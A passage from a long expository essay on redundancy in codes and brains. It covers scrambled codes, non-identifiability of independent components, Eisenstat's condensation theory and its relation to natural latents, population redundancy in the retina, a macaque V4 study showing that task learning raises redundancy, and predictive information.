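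But manifest redundancy differs from the redundancy condition. Suppose a crack appears in one patch of a wall in 1 per cent of photographs. An element for the crack would be silent 99 per cent of the time, so it would have 0.92 bits of manifest redundancy, even though no other patch shows whether the crack is there. An element for the sun, which is out half the time, would have no manifest redundancy, even though every patch shows whether the sun is out. How rarely an element is active therefore doesn't indicate how widely the world repeats the information it carries. Barlow also wanted his sparse code to keep as much of the original information as possible, including details like the crack.

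Barlow's reasons for grouping things together also differ from those in natural abstraction. He allowed two inputs to activate the same elements when the animal doesn't need to tell them apart, for instance when an action it has learned for one also suits the other. Two animals with different needs could therefore group the same inputs differently, whereas a natural latent depends only on the probabilities of the parts.

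## Does a code without redundancy have to contain the concepts?

In the example of the wall, one of the efficient code's thirteen elements was the state of the sun, the only thing that all four patches show. But other codes with no element for the sun remove just as much redundancy and keep just as much information.

### A scrambled code

We can make one by replacing the element for the sun with one that is on when exactly one of two things is true: the sun is out, or the first patch has a crack (the exclusive-or of the two). The other twelve elements stay the same. The new element is on half the time, and knowing whether there is a crack doesn't help predict it, because the sun has an even chance of being out either way. So the code still consists of thirteen independent fair bits, with no redundancy. It also loses no information, since the sun is out whenever exactly one of the new element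 and the crack element is on. But no single element carries any information about the sun.

Codes like this are typical. There are more than 10⁴⁰ reversible codes in which each element combines some of the original thirteen bits and is on when an odd number of those bits are on. All of these codes have thirteen independent elements, but only one in 630 has an element for the sun.

Barlow's preference for manifest redundancy doesn't help to choose between these codes, because every element of each is on exactly half the time. The redundancy condition for natural latents does help, because you can detect the sun from any patch, while the second, third and fourth patches give no information about the scrambled element.

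The most compact code sometimes has to encode separate things together. *Condensation and relevance* (2026) gives the example of a weather record in zeros and ones. If half of all days are sunny, a quarter cloudy and a quarter rainy, the codes 0, 10 and 11 are ideal, and each day has its own bits. If the three kinds of weather are equally common, a day carries log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, but these codes take 1.67 bits on average. Encoding five days together takes only 1.6 bits per day, because their 243 possible combinations fit into eight bits, but then no particular bits stand for any one day.

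The wall example makes scrambling unusually easy because each of its bits is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If the sun were out in nine photographs out of ten, the scrambled element and the crack would share 0.53 bits of information, and a search for independent elements would choose the sun over the scrambled element. One might therefore hope that independence is enough to find the right elements in real data, where few features are present exactly half the time.

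### Too many independent components

That hope is justified for linear mixtures of non-Gaussian sources, the case independent component analysis handles. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) calls such a model identifiable, meaning that enough data would determine its parts uniquely.

The hope fails when the mixing can take any form. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, proved that there are always infinitely many solutions in that case. One construction works for any two continuous quantities, such as people's heights and weights. We replace each weight with its percentile among people of the same height. These percentiles are spread evenly at every height, so they are independent of height, and we can work out the weight from the height and the percentile. Height therefore qualifies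 as an independent component, but so does weight, if we pair it with each person's height percentile among people of that weight. Neither code has an element for what height and weight have in common, such as overall build. Non-Gaussianity no longer helps, because we can stretch any component to have whatever distribution we like.

Machine-learning researchers ran into the same problem with *disentangled* representations, in which each element corresponds to one underlying factor, such as an object's size or colour. They wanted networks to learn these without being told what the factors were. Locatello and colleagues proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) that this is impossible in general. One can stretch each of two independent factors until its distribution is Gaussian, rotate the pair by 45 degrees and undo the stretching.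 The results are independent and have the same distributions as the original factors, but each now depends on both of them. A model built on the mixed factors can produce exactly the same data as a model built on the originals, yet a representation that is disentangled for one model is entangled for the other. Even with infinite data, one couldn't tell which model is right, as *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) emphasises.

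The theorem is about arbitrary data, so a method could still succeed in practice. Real scenes have structure, and a particular method may happen to favour the true factors over the mixed ones. That success would depend on the structure and the method's biases, because independence alone isn't enough to distinguish true factors from mixed ones.

Researchers have since proved uniqueness by making additional assumptions. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) assumes that a further variable is observed, such as the time or a class label, on which the distributions of the sources depend. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (Zheng and colleagues, 2025) shows that hidden concepts are identifiable if the data include sufficiently diverse classes, without assuming what type of concepts they are. Most existing guarantees apply only to particular kinds of model, so *Concept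 Modulation Models* (Yi, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common framework.

### Notebooks and questions

For the wall, the division into patches is the extra information that rules out scrambling. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (*Condensation: a theory of concepts*, 2025) relies on a division of this kind. Eisenstat judges a code by how much of it one has to read to answer questions, not by its total length.

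Abram Demski's review *Condensation* (2025) explains the theory with the example of an information desk. Guests arrive with one or more questions from a known list. The answers are in notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer, and a clerk has to fetch every notebook tagged with any of the guest's questions. The only aim is to minimize the amount of text the clerk fetches. If fluid mechanics and population dynamics both require differential equations, it is best to put the equations in one notebook with both tags. If they were copied into both subject notebooks instead, the clerk would fetch no more text for a guest who asked about one subject, but would fetch the equations twice for a guest who asked about both.

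In the formal version, the questions are the *given variables* X₁ to Xₙ, and the notebooks are latent variables. Let Y_A be the notebook tagged with the set of questions A. The notebooks that carry a question's tag must together contain its full answer. For a guest who asks the set of questions B, the *conditioned score* is

score(B) = Σ H(Y_A | every notebook that has all of A's tags and more),

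where the sum runs over every A that has a question in common with B.

The entropies are conditional because a clerk who fetches one notebook also fetches every notebook that has the same tags and more, so the narrower notebook can be written for a reader who has the wider ones. Suppose half of all photographs are sunny, and a nail casts a visible shadow in half of the sunny ones and in none of the dull ones. Eisenstat's *simple score* would count the shadow's full entropy of 0.81 bits, while the conditioned score counts only the 0.5 bits that remain for a reader who already knows whether the sun is out.

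Neither score can be lower than the joint entropy of the answers, H(X_B). If the conditioned score equals this minimum for every set of questions, the notebooks form a *perfect condensation*.

Let the questions for the wall be the contents of the four patches. The costs in bits are then:

| Patches asked for | Minimum | Orderly code | Scrambled code | Each patch stored separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
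| First | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Second | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Second and third | 7 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| All four | 13 | 13 | 13 | 16 |

The orderly code, with its own element for the sun, is a perfect condensation. In the scrambled code, the state of the sun can't be worked out without knowing about the crack in the first patch, so a guest who asks only about the second patch has to read about the crack as well. Separate storage keeps four copies of the sun's state, and a guest who asks about everything has to read all four. The conditioned score penalises both the scrambling and the copies, whereas total length would penalise only the copies.

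*Relating almost perfect condensation conditions* (2026) splits the excess cost into two terms, neither of which can be negative:

score(B) − H(X_B) = D + H(Y_B | X_B).

Here Y_B is all the notebooks the clerk fetches. D is the dependence between them that notebooks with more tags don't explain, and H(Y_B | X_B) is the information in them that the answers don't reveal. When each patch has its own notebook and a guest asks for all four, D is 3 bits and H(Y_B | X_B) is zero. When a guest asks for the second patch in the scrambled code, D is zero and H(Y_B | X_B) is 1 bit. The two terms are closely related to the errors in the mediation and redundancy conditions.

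### What two good condensations have in common

Eisenstat's agreement theorem concerns two people who separately organise the same given variables. If both arrive at perfect condensations, then for any set of tags, one person's notebooks with at least those tags, taken together, determine the other's, and vice versa. A more general version covers condensations that are only nearly perfect. In the talk *Concepts, information, and objectivity*, Eisenstat (2026) described the result as an approximate isomorphism between two sets of latent variables.

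The guarantee covers collections of notebooks, but not each notebook separately. Suppose that damp spreads across the first two patches in half of all photographs, independently of everything else. One perfect condensation has a notebook for the sun with all four tags, a notebook for the damp with two, and a notebook for each patch's private marks. The damp notebook could instead contain the exclusive-or of the damp and the sun. The condensation would still be perfect, because any clerk who fetches that notebook also fetches the sun's, and the guest can use the two together to work out whether the wall is damp.

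Condensation therefore penalises a code that mixes private detail into widely shared information, but not one that mixes widely shared information into private detail. It also can't separate two facts that all four patches show, because both belong in the notebook with all four tags. So condensation, too, gives no mathematical reason to treat a gear's speed and temperature as two concepts.

### How condensation relates to natural latents

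The damp wall has no natural latent over its four patches. Given only the state of the sun, the first two patches still depend on each other, and the other two patches don't show whether there is damp. But the condensation yields a *weak natural latent*, which mediates between the parts and can be recovered when any one part is missing. It consists of every notebook with more than one tag, and here those notebooks contain the sun and the damp. Given both, the patches are independent, and if the first patch is lost, the second still shows both.

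The construction works for any perfect condensation, and approximately for nearly perfect ones. But it doesn't recover everyday concepts, because the weaker form of redundancy is the one Wentworth found too lax.

The same condensation also yields ordinary natural latents over smaller groups of patches. The sun is a natural latent over the second, third and fourth patches, and the sun and damp together are a natural latent over the first two. In general, the notebooks whose tags include every member of a group form a natural latent over that group if its members share almost nothing else.

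There is also a proof in the opposite direction. Given a natural latent Λ, put it in a notebook with every tag, and put each part in a notebook of its own. The excess cost of answering the questions B is then

score(B) − H(X_B) = TC(X_B | Λ) + H(Λ | X_B).

If Λ meets both conditions to within ε bits, each term on the right is at most ε, so any set of questions requires at most 2ε bits more than the minimum. For the boiler and its slightly unreliable thermometers, the excess is at most 0.011 bits.

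This makes Wentworth and Lorell's uniqueness result a special case of Eisenstat's theorem, at least when the conditions hold exactly. Two natural latents over the same parts give two perfect condensations, each with one notebook that has every tag. By the agreement theorem, those two notebooks determine each other.

A condensation also includes the private detail that a natural latent leaves out, storing it in notebooks with a single tag. It therefore keeps all the information in the given variables, as Barlow's reversible codes do, but adds a rule about where the shared information should go.

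### When no good condensation exists

Perfect condensation is rare for much the same reason that exact natural latents are rare. It requires that a notebook with several tags contain only what each of the tagged answers reveals by itself. Three coins placed to show an even number of heads can't be condensed perfectly, because no two of them share any information. If each coin has its own notebook, a guest who asks about all three has to read three bits, although the coins carry only two. If one notebook holds everything, a guest who asks about one coin has to read two bits instead of one. Demski notes that some systems don't allow even an approximately perfect condensation.

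Noise is a problem even where notebooks can share information. A single flip doesn't reveal a coin's bias, so the bias can't go in a shared notebook without some inefficiency. In *Research directions in condensation* (2026), Eisenstat proposes a looser standard called *almost perfect condensation*, which requires that a notebook be recoverable from a certain number of the tagged answers rather than from just one. His example is a set of dice with unknown biases, where each observation is the sum of rolls of two dice. One sum reveals little about either die, but enough sums reveal the biases quite accurately.

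Two almost perfect condensations match notebook for notebook if the sets of tags differ enough. Otherwise, it may take a few of one person's notebooks to determine one of the other's. Eisenstat would like examples less artificial than the dice.

Pictures of natural scenes, which provided much of the evidence for efficient coding, are a difficult case. Suppose one notebook describes the overall shape of a tree, another describes a large branch, and the tags are points in the picture. Eisenstat's looser standard uses a single number to set both how many points a person must see to recover a notebook and how much two notebooks' tags must differ. It is hard to judge the shape of the tree without seeing the area around the branch, so the number should be high. But then the tags for the tree and the branch are too similar for the two notebooks to count as separate. Eisenstat thinks there are reasons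 to expect that the colours at different points in a scene often have no almost perfect condensation.

Demski also objects that the theory ignores how much computation is needed, as natural latents do, and that its rule for fetching notebooks seems artificial. If guests asked only one question at a time and storage didn't matter, the best system would compress each answer separately, with no shared notebooks. Demski suggests penalizing storage as well as retrieval. If only storage mattered, the best system would compress everything together. A theory of concepts might lie somewhere between these two systems, but nobody has worked it out.

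The result also depends on the choice of given variables. Demski points out that dividing observations into variables already puts a conceptual frame on them, and *Condensation and relevance* adds that two people must agree at least on which given variables exist. Eisenstat regards Wentworth's theory as too objective and doesn't believe in one universally correct way to represent the world. But once the given variables are fixed, his theorem leaves little choice about the latent ones. In the wall example, the questions were about the patches. If they were about the elements of the scrambled code instead, the perfect condensation would have thirteen notebooks with one tag each, and no notebook would contain the state of the sun.

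## Do real neural populations remove redundancy, and what does learning change?

The classic tests of efficient coding, such as Laughlin's in the fly and Dan's in the cat, examined one cell at a time. To find out whether the cells in a population duplicate each other's information, experimenters have to record from many of them at once.

### Overlap in the salamander's retina

Population redundancy is the sum of the information that cells carry separately about a stimulus, minus the information they carry together. Experimenters can measure it in a group of any size. Suppose one cell carries 6 bits a second about a film, another carries 10, and the pair carries 13. Their redundancy is then 3 bits a second. In *Redundancy in the Population Code of the Retina*, Puchalla, Schneidman and colleagues (2005) divide a pair's redundancy by the information from the less informative cell, which here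 gives a fractional redundancy of 3/6, or 0.5. The fraction is 0 if the cells carry entirely different information and 1 if one of them adds nothing to the other.

Researchers laid pieces of salamander retina on an array of electrodes and recorded from the ganglion cells while showing each natural film clip 100 to 300 times. In some clips an object moved in front of a still camera, and in others the camera panned or jumped to imitate movements of the eyes or body.

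Most of the 1,838 pairs of cells were nearly independent, even when the cells were close together. But about 40 per cent of close neighbours had a redundancy above 5 per cent, and some reached 50 per cent. There was almost no synergy. Some cells half a millimetre apart were also redundant, although the centre of a typical receptive field has a radius of only about a tenth of a millimetre. Puchalla and colleagues estimated that each ganglion cell is redundant with about 114 others, by an average of 14 per cent for the nearest and 7 per cent for the most distant. For a typical cell, these redundancies add up to about eleven times the information it carries.

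The sum counts the same information many times, because the overlaps themselves overlap. To allow for this, Puchalla and colleagues assumed that redundancy is uniform throughout the population. If each cell carries I, each pair duplicates δ, and n cells together carry Iₙ, then adding another cell gives

Iₙ₊₁ = (1 − δ/I) Iₙ + I.

If δ/I is 10 per cent, roughly the measured value, ten cells carry 6.5 times as much information as one, twenty carry 8.8 times as much, and a hundred carry 10 times as much. Further cells add almost nothing. On this estimate, the retina represents each piece of visual information about ten times over. *Retinal Coding of Visual Scenes*, a commentary on this result, points out that the optic nerve is the bottleneck where efficiency should matter most, which makes the redundancy surprising.

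The tenfold figure is an extrapolation from pairs. It would change if the overlaps were uneven, or if larger groups of cells had dependencies that don't show up in pairs. But a more direct experiment also found a great deal of duplication. In *High Accuracy Decoding of Dynamical Motion from a Large Retinal Population*, the experimenters reconstructed the path of a moving bar from the activity of salamander ganglion cells. Accuracy rose quickly with the first few cells and then levelled off, and several separate groups of cells could each reconstruct the path precisely. (The position of a bar is a much simpler variable than a natural film, so one would expect accuracy to level off sooner.)

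Ganglion cells duplicate one another mainly because their receptive fields overlap and they draw on the same receptors, rather than because the films are redundant. Puchalla and colleagues also used a flickering checkerboard whose squares changed independently, so the stimulus had almost no redundancy. The overlaps for a typical cell still added up to 10.8 times its information, compared with 11.0 for natural films. Natural films added some redundancy between more distant cells, but most pairs whose receptive-field centres didn't overlap were independent.

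So the retina handles the redundancy in the scene quite well but adds more by duplicating signals. Atick and Redlich's theory omits this duplication because it assumes that receptive fields tile the retina. In the salamander, each point lies within about 60 receptive fields. Anatomical estimates of overlap are similar for mammals, at 40 to 55 in the cat and about 40 in the rabbit, so Puchalla and colleagues expect mammalian retinas to be highly redundant too. They add that mammals have more types of ganglion cell, which may reduce the duplication somewhat.

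### Thresholds remove more correlation than surrounds do

Experimenters have since shown salamander retinas a flickering pattern with the same correlations across space and time as natural scenes. The cells' firing was far less correlated than the pattern. Correlations between cells disappeared when the cells were about 0.4 millimetres apart, while those in the pattern extended at least twice as far.

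This agrees with what Atick and Redlich predicted, but the mechanism is mostly different. They attributed decorrelation to the inhibitory surround of the receptive field. At a distance of 0.3 millimetres, retinal processing removed 92 per cent of the correlation. The surround accounted for only about a quarter of that reduction, and noise for about 15 per cent. The remaining 60 per cent came from nonlinear processing, especially the cells' high thresholds.

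A ganglion cell with a high threshold is silent most of the time and fires a brief burst when its input is strong. Two cells with moderately similar inputs will often fire at different moments, because one cell's input can cross its threshold when the other's doesn't. *Inferring hidden structure in multilayered neural circuits* places the most important threshold a step earlier, at the synapses of the bipolar cells, which connect receptors to ganglion cells.

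High thresholds also make good use of each cell. A typical salamander ganglion cell in these experiments fired 1.1 impulses a second on average. In a simple model, a cell with that average rate conveys the most information if it is silent 94.5 per cent of the time and fires at 20 impulses a second for the rest. Real cells came fairly close to the best possible performance for their firing rates, with a median of 73 per cent of the maximum for salamander cells and 81 per cent for macaque cells.

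But low correlation doesn't guarantee low redundancy. In the same kind of model, raising the threshold while keeping the average firing rate fixed made the cells less correlated but more redundant. Correlation measures only the linear relation between two responses, so it can miss much of the dependence between cells that are usually silent. Individual ganglion cells can therefore be close to optimal and only weakly correlated even when the population is highly redundant.

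Mammalian retinas don't seem to remove correlation completely either. *Transformation of Stimulus Correlations by the Retina* reports that they keep a moderate level of correlation between ganglion cells, whether the stimulus is a white-noise checkerboard or a natural film. The cells adapt to more correlated stimuli by responding faster and with slightly stronger surrounds.

Karamanlis, Khani and colleagues (2025), in *Nonlinear receptive fields evoke redundant retinal coding of natural scenes*, included the gaze shifts that dominate natural vision and found that the amount of decorrelation depended on the type of cell. Some types showed substantial decorrelation, but others, including primate parasol cells, were highly correlated, especially when the gaze landed on a part of the scene with strong local contrast. Even ON cells, which respond to brightening, and OFF cells, which respond to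 dimming, sometimes fired together, although such pairs had been independent in the salamander. Here, nonlinear processing caused the redundancy, because a sudden change of image activated many receptive fields at once and the surrounds didn't suppress the response effectively.

### When copies are worth having

One reason a good code might contain copies is that cells are noisy. Suppose a light is on half the time, and a cell that signals whether it is on is wrong one time in ten. The cell conveys 0.53 bits about the light. Three such cells with independent errors together convey 0.86 bits, and the majority is wrong only 2.8 per cent of the time. Their separate contributions add up to 1.59 bits, so 0.73 bits are redundant.

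This redundancy isn't wasteful if there is only one light to signal. With three independent lights, the cells convey more in total by signalling one each. Giving all three cells to the same light makes sense only if mistakes about that light matter much more than mistakes about the others. The best amount of copying depends on how noisy the cells are, how many there are, and how much they have to signal.

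Doi and Lewicki (2014), in *A Simple Model of Optimal Population Coding for Sensory Systems*, worked out a more general case that includes distortion and noise in the sensory signal, noise in the neurons and limited resources. Their model gives the best way to include redundancy for any ratio of receptors to ganglion cells. Some duplication is therefore compatible with efficient coding, although it contradicts the simpler claim that the elements of an efficient code are always independent.

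Some evidence suggests that the retina's redundancy works like an error-correcting code. *Error-Robust Modes of the Retinal Population Code* describes recordings from about 150 salamander ganglion cells with largely overlapping receptive fields. The exact firing pattern varied when the same film played again, but the patterns fell into a modest number of groups, or "modes". The mode was far more reliable across showings than the exact pattern, and the sequence of modes still gave a detailed representation of the film. *Clustering of Neural Activity* argues that such groups form only when correlations between cells are strong enough, and that this is why the retina has so many types of ganglion cell. Cells correlated this strongly carry less total information than independent cells with the same firing rates could.

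Redundancy can correct errors, but that doesn't show that the retina has it for that purpose. Puchalla and colleagues mention other possible uses, such as giving important features more influence on later neurons, and accept that it may have no use. Karamanlis and colleagues doubt that the strong correlations they found are there to counteract noise.

Schneidman, Puchalla and colleagues (2011), in *Synergy from Silence in a Combinatorial Neural Code*, point out that the usual measures of redundancy average over all the patterns of activity in a population. A pair of cells could be redundant overall even if one rare pattern, such as one cell firing while the other is silent, is especially informative.

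### Later stages of hearing and vision

Simoncelli predicted in 2003 that each stage of processing would reduce the dependence between neurons. The best support among these recordings comes from hearing. In *Reduction of information redundancy in the ascending auditory pathway*, Chechik, Anderson and colleagues (2006) played natural sounds and recorded from three successive stages of the pathway, the inferior colliculus in the midbrain, the auditory thalamus and the primary auditory cortex. Neurons in the inferior colliculus were substantially more redundant than those in the thalamus or cortex. Their redundancy was closely related to the frequencies they responded to, as expected if neurons that prefer the same frequencies respond to the same sounds.

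Chechik and colleagues suggest that redundancy reduction may be a general principle of neural organisation. They emphasise that it makes complex sounds easier to identify from the activity of cortical neurons. This advantage is closer to Barlow's later view, that a code should make useful structure easy to find, than to his original concern with saving impulses.

In vision, *Information encoding in the inferior temporal visual cortex* (2004) reports low redundancy at a late stage of processing. The experimenters measured how much information the activity of macaque neurons carried about which of 20 stimuli the animal was looking at. Redundancy between neurons was about 4 to 10 per cent, and the information grew almost in proportion to the number of cells.

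However, weak overlap between cells is hard to notice in a small group. By Puchalla and colleagues' formula, if each pair of cells duplicated 5 per cent of what one cell carries, ten cells would carry 8 times as much as one. That is close to the 10 times they would carry without duplication, but a hundred cells would carry only about 20 times as much as one. Low redundancy in a small sample therefore doesn't show that the whole area has little duplication.

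Redundancy isn't always low in the cortex either. Puchalla and colleagues cite pairs of neurons in the macaque's primary visual cortex with redundancies of up to about 50 per cent. In the part of the rat's cortex that processes touch, neurons in the same cluster duplicated about 20 per cent of their joint information about whisker movements. These percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the stimuli and methods of calculation differ. Barlow's argument from the number of cortical neurons doesn't settle how redundant the cortex is, because spare capacity needn't hold duplicate information.

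### Rival predictions about learning

Researchers can also test what sensory neurons do by measuring how their redundancy changes as an animal learns. In *Task learning increases information redundancy of neural responses in macaque visual cortex*, Liu, Pletenev and colleagues (2026) compared two views that predict opposite changes.

In the classic view, the visual system transforms an image in stages until the features that matter for behaviour are easy to read out. On this view, learning should make sensory neurons less redundant. The brain might rewire its connections to remove regularities in the training images (Liu and colleagues cite Attneave and Barlow for this idea), or attention might suppress fluctuations that neurons share.

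In the other view, which Liu and colleagues call *generative inference*, sensory neurons represent beliefs about the causes of an image. These beliefs combine evidence from the eyes with expectations from higher areas of the brain, much as the estimates in Rao and Ballard's model do. Suppose a monkey has to decide whether a noisy pattern is mainly horizontal or mainly vertical. Once it has learned that the whole pattern has one orientation, a horizontal patch in one corner is a reason to expect horizontal patches elsewhere. If a higher area sends this expectation back to the sensory neurons, each neuron will carry some of the same evidence as the others. Learning should therefore make the neurons more redundant.

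### Fisher information, real and shuffled

To test these predictions, Liu and colleagues used *linear Fisher information*, which measures how precisely a weighted sum of neural responses can distinguish between slightly different stimuli. As Liu and colleagues define it,

I = f′ᵀ Σ⁻¹ f′,

where f′ lists how much each neuron's average response changes per unit of change in the stimulus, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the responses to a fixed stimulus. For a single neuron, this is the squared change in its average response divided by its variance.

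They then calculated what the information would be if the neurons didn't fluctuate together. To do this, they shuffled each neuron's responses separately among trials with the same stimulus. Each neuron kept the same average and variance, but the correlations between neurons disappeared. The shuffled information is the sum of what the neurons carry individually, so the difference

I_redundancy = I_shuffle − I_real

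is a version of population redundancy that uses Fisher information instead of Shannon's.

For example, two neurons might each carry one unit of information and have fluctuations with a correlation of 0.1. If both prefer horizontal patterns, a shared random increase in their activity looks like a more horizontal pattern. Together they carry 2/1.1, or 1.82 units, so 0.18 units are redundant. If one prefers horizontal and the other vertical, subtracting one response from the other removes part of the shared fluctuation. The pair then carries 2/0.9, or 2.22 units, so it is synergistic.

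Correlations that resemble the effect of a change in the stimulus are *information-limiting*, because adding more neurons doesn't average them out. If a hundred neurons all preferred horizontal, with a correlation of 0.1 between each pair, together they would carry only 9.2 times as much information as one neuron. Adding more neurons could never raise that above 10 times.

### Two monkeys learn two tasks

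Liu and colleagues trained two macaques, R and G, on two tasks each. The monkeys had to tell horizontal patterns from vertical ones in the cardinal task, and one diagonal from the other in the oblique task. Each pattern was flickering visual noise in which one orientation was stronger than the rest. After watching it for 1.6 seconds, the monkey answered by looking at one of two targets.

Over weeks of training, an array of 96 electrodes recorded from V4, an area in the middle of the visual pathway. It recorded an average of 34 units per session in monkey R and 83 in monkey G, where a unit is a single neuron or a few neurons whose signals the experimenters couldn't separate. To make sessions comparable, the experimenters analysed random samples of units and kept the sample size the same throughout each training period. They also gave each session a learning index, which is high if the monkey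 relies on the right orientations and its choices closely follow the stimulus.

Redundancy was close to zero at the start of all four training periods and significantly higher late in every one. By the end, roughly half of each neuron's information was redundant with that of other recorded neurons. Redundancy also rose and fell with the learning index from session to session:

| Training period | Units in each sample | Correlation of redundancy with learning | Correlation of real information with learning | Late in training, more redundancy than in passive viewing? |
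|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monkey R, cardinal | 17 | 0.74 | 0.68 | Yes |
| Monkey R, oblique | 18 | 0.70 | 0.73 | No significant difference |
| Monkey G, oblique | 44 | 0.61 | −0.15 (not significant) | Yes |
| Monkey G, cardinal | 55 | 0.65 | 0.58 | Yes |

In three of the four periods, the real information rose with learning but the shuffled information rose faster, so redundancy increased without the neurons losing information as a group. For example, suppose that twenty neurons start with one unit each and no redundancy. If each later carries 2.5 units, half of which is redundant, the shuffled information rises from 20 to 50 and the real information from 20 to 25.

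Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in a 256-neuron computer model of generative inference. Samples of 8 or 32 neurons carried more information after learning, because each neuron had received information from the others. The whole population carried slightly less, since processing can't create information about the stimulus. The recordings covered only a small fraction of V4, so they are comparable to the model's small samples and don't show whether V4 as a whole gained or lost information.

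This redistribution may explain why a single sensory neuron can be about as good at a task as the whole animal, even though the animal could combine signals from many neurons. If each neuron already carries much of the same information as the others, combining them adds little.

### The passive-viewing control

At the end of most sessions, the monkeys saw similar patterns without having to judge them. They only had to keep their eyes still and then look at a target in a random direction. Redundancy during this passive viewing didn't increase consistently with learning. Late in training, it was lower than during the task in three of the four periods. Early in training, redundancy didn't differ significantly between passive viewing and the task in any of the three periods with data.

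The recordings came from the same group of neurons on the same day, so permanent changes in the connections from the eyes to V4 can't easily explain the difference. The difference seems to depend on the monkey actively doing the task. The comparison isn't perfect, because the passive presentations were fewer and lasted only 0.4 seconds, but Liu and colleagues divided the task trials into equally short intervals to compensate.

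Generative inference also predicts that redundancy builds up during a trial, as early evidence shapes the interpretation of later frames. Late in training, redundancy increased over the 1.6 seconds in three of the four periods. In monkey R's cardinal task it didn't, but Liu and colleagues found an increase within the first 450 milliseconds using a finer analysis. They looked for this quicker rise only after the original test had failed, so it is weaker evidence than the other three increases.

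The main exception was monkey G's oblique task, in which redundancy increased with learning but the real information didn't. This monkey also seemed to solve the task differently, mostly by checking whether one of the two diagonals was present. Another result doesn't fit the simplest version of the model, in which the neurons best at distinguishing the two orientations become the most redundant. They did when Liu and colleagues ranked the neurons by their responses during the task, but hardly at all when they ranked them by their responses during passive viewing. A plausible explanation, though one made after the fact, is that the orientations the animal has learned to use differ from the correct ones. In the model, a mismatch of 20 degrees is enough to remove the difference in redundancy.

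The main finding is fairly robust for a study of two animals. It held separately for single neurons and for multi-neuron units, and it remained after controlling for eye movements. The cause is less certain. Feedback from higher areas would explain why the effect depends on the task, but connections within the visual cortex could also spread information between neurons, and the experiment didn't block either route. Liu and colleagues accept that redundancy may make it easier to read out information or to learn.

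The result is strong evidence against the claim that learning always makes sensory neurons less redundant, but much weaker evidence against efficient coding in the retina, where the problem is how to send an unpredictable image through an optic nerve with limited capacity. In an earlier conference abstract, *Task learning increases information redundancy of population responses in macaque V4*, Liu, Pletenev and colleagues (2025) described the two frameworks as complementary and their predictions as "seemingly contradictory".

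### Why earlier experiments seemed to find the opposite

Other neuroscientists had concluded that learning improves behaviour by reducing harmful correlations. Ni and colleagues (2018), for example, found that the average correlation between pairs of neurons in the visual cortex fell as animals learned a perceptual task. Liu and colleagues argue that such results are compatible with theirs. Both Ni and colleagues and Gu and colleagues (2011) reported changes in average correlations, which don't show whether the correlations limit information.

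We can see why with four neurons, two that prefer horizontal and two that prefer vertical, each carrying one unit of information. Suppose every pair starts with a correlation of 0.1. The shared fluctuations partly cancel when we compare the two groups, so the real information is 4.44 units, more than the shuffled total of 4. Now suppose learning changes the correlation between neurons with opposite preferences to −0.1. The average correlation drops from 0.1 to about −0.03. But when the horizontal neurons' activity randomly rises, the vertical neurons' activity now tends to fall, as it would if the pattern were more horizontal. The real information falls to 3.08 units, and redundancy rises from −0.44 to 0.92.

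In the V4 recordings, redundancy increased in all four training periods, while average correlations fell in one, rose in another and stayed about the same in the other two. The earlier results could therefore be consistent with rising redundancy, but this doesn't show that redundancy rose in those experiments. Testing that would require calculating the real and shuffled information from the earlier recordings.

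Sanayei and colleagues (2018) did compare the two quantities, and Liu and colleagues say those results seem to agree with their own. Sanayei and colleagues proposed that redundancy was low before learning because the neurons had little information to share. Liu and colleagues reply that in their own data the redundant proportion of each neuron's information also increased, which an increase in information alone wouldn't explain.

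### Copies in the brain and repetition in the world

Redundancy between neurons is different from redundancy in the world. In the apartment building, forty thermometers repeat the state of the boiler, but the caretaker needs to log it only once. If the caretaker and the deputy both recorded the post, the log would contain two copies of something that no thermometer shows. Natural latents depend on what parts of the world have in common, so the number of neurons that carry a piece of information doesn't show whether it belongs to a natural latent.

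The experiment on V4 therefore bears on natural latents only indirectly. The orientation of the patterns was repeated information, since the orientation at one place or moment helped to predict it at others. If the signal is strong enough that either half of a trial reveals the orientation, then the orientation is roughly a natural latent over the two halves. The monkeys learned to infer this shared variable, and individual neurons came to carry more information about it, as one would expect if brains track what different parts of the world have in common.

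But Liu and colleagues rewarded the monkeys for reporting the orientation, so the experiment can't show whether the monkeys would have picked it out just because it was repeated. A more direct test would reward them for reporting a detail in one corner of the pattern that can't be inferred from the rest. If neurons that respond to other parts of the pattern also came to carry information about that detail, their redundancy would reflect what the monkey needed for the task, because the pattern shows the detail only once.

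## Do perception and human categories keep shared information and drop the rest?

An efficient code for the four-patch wall stores all twelve private marks, while a natural latent leaves them out. Evidence about what senses and minds discard should therefore help decide between the two theories. But whether a detail is private depends on how we divide the world into parts. For an animal that has to act, the most useful division may be between past and future.

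### What the past shares with the future

Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby (2001), in *Predictability, complexity and learning*, call the mutual information between past and future observations *predictive information*. Let H(T) be the entropy of a stretch of observations of length T. If the statistics stay the same over time, a past of length T and a future of length T′ share

I_pred = H(T) + H(T′) − H(T + T′).

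This is a total correlation with two parts, the past and the future, so it measures what repeats over time.

The entropy of a long record has one component that grows in proportion to the record's length and another that grows more slowly. The proportional component cancels out of the formula for predictive information, leaving only the slower one. So as the record gets longer, the fraction of its information that helps with prediction falls toward zero.

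Carol's coin of unknown bias shows how small the predictive fraction of a record can be. A record of 1,000 flips contains about 726 bits, but only about 4.4 of them help predict later flips, because the record is useful for prediction only as evidence about the bias. A million flips contain about 721,000 bits, of which about 9.4 are predictive. In general, if a process has K unknown parameters, the predictive information in N observations grows roughly as (K/2) log₂ N. It can grow faster if no finite number of parameters describes the process, and Bialek and colleagues saw hints that this is true of language.

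They conclude that information with no predictive value is useless to an animal, which would do well to separate out the predictive information. Acting takes time, so sensory data can guide an action only if they carry information about the world when the animal acts.

Keeping predictive information sounds like natural abstraction, but the parts being compared are different. A crack in the first patch of the wall is private detail when the parts are the four patches, but it is shared between today's photograph and tomorrow's because it will still be there. Every patch shows whether the sun is out, but if the weather changes at random from day to day, that doesn't help predict tomorrow's photograph. An animal could keep all the predictive information in a scene and still keep many details that appear in only one place.

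### Choosing what to preserve

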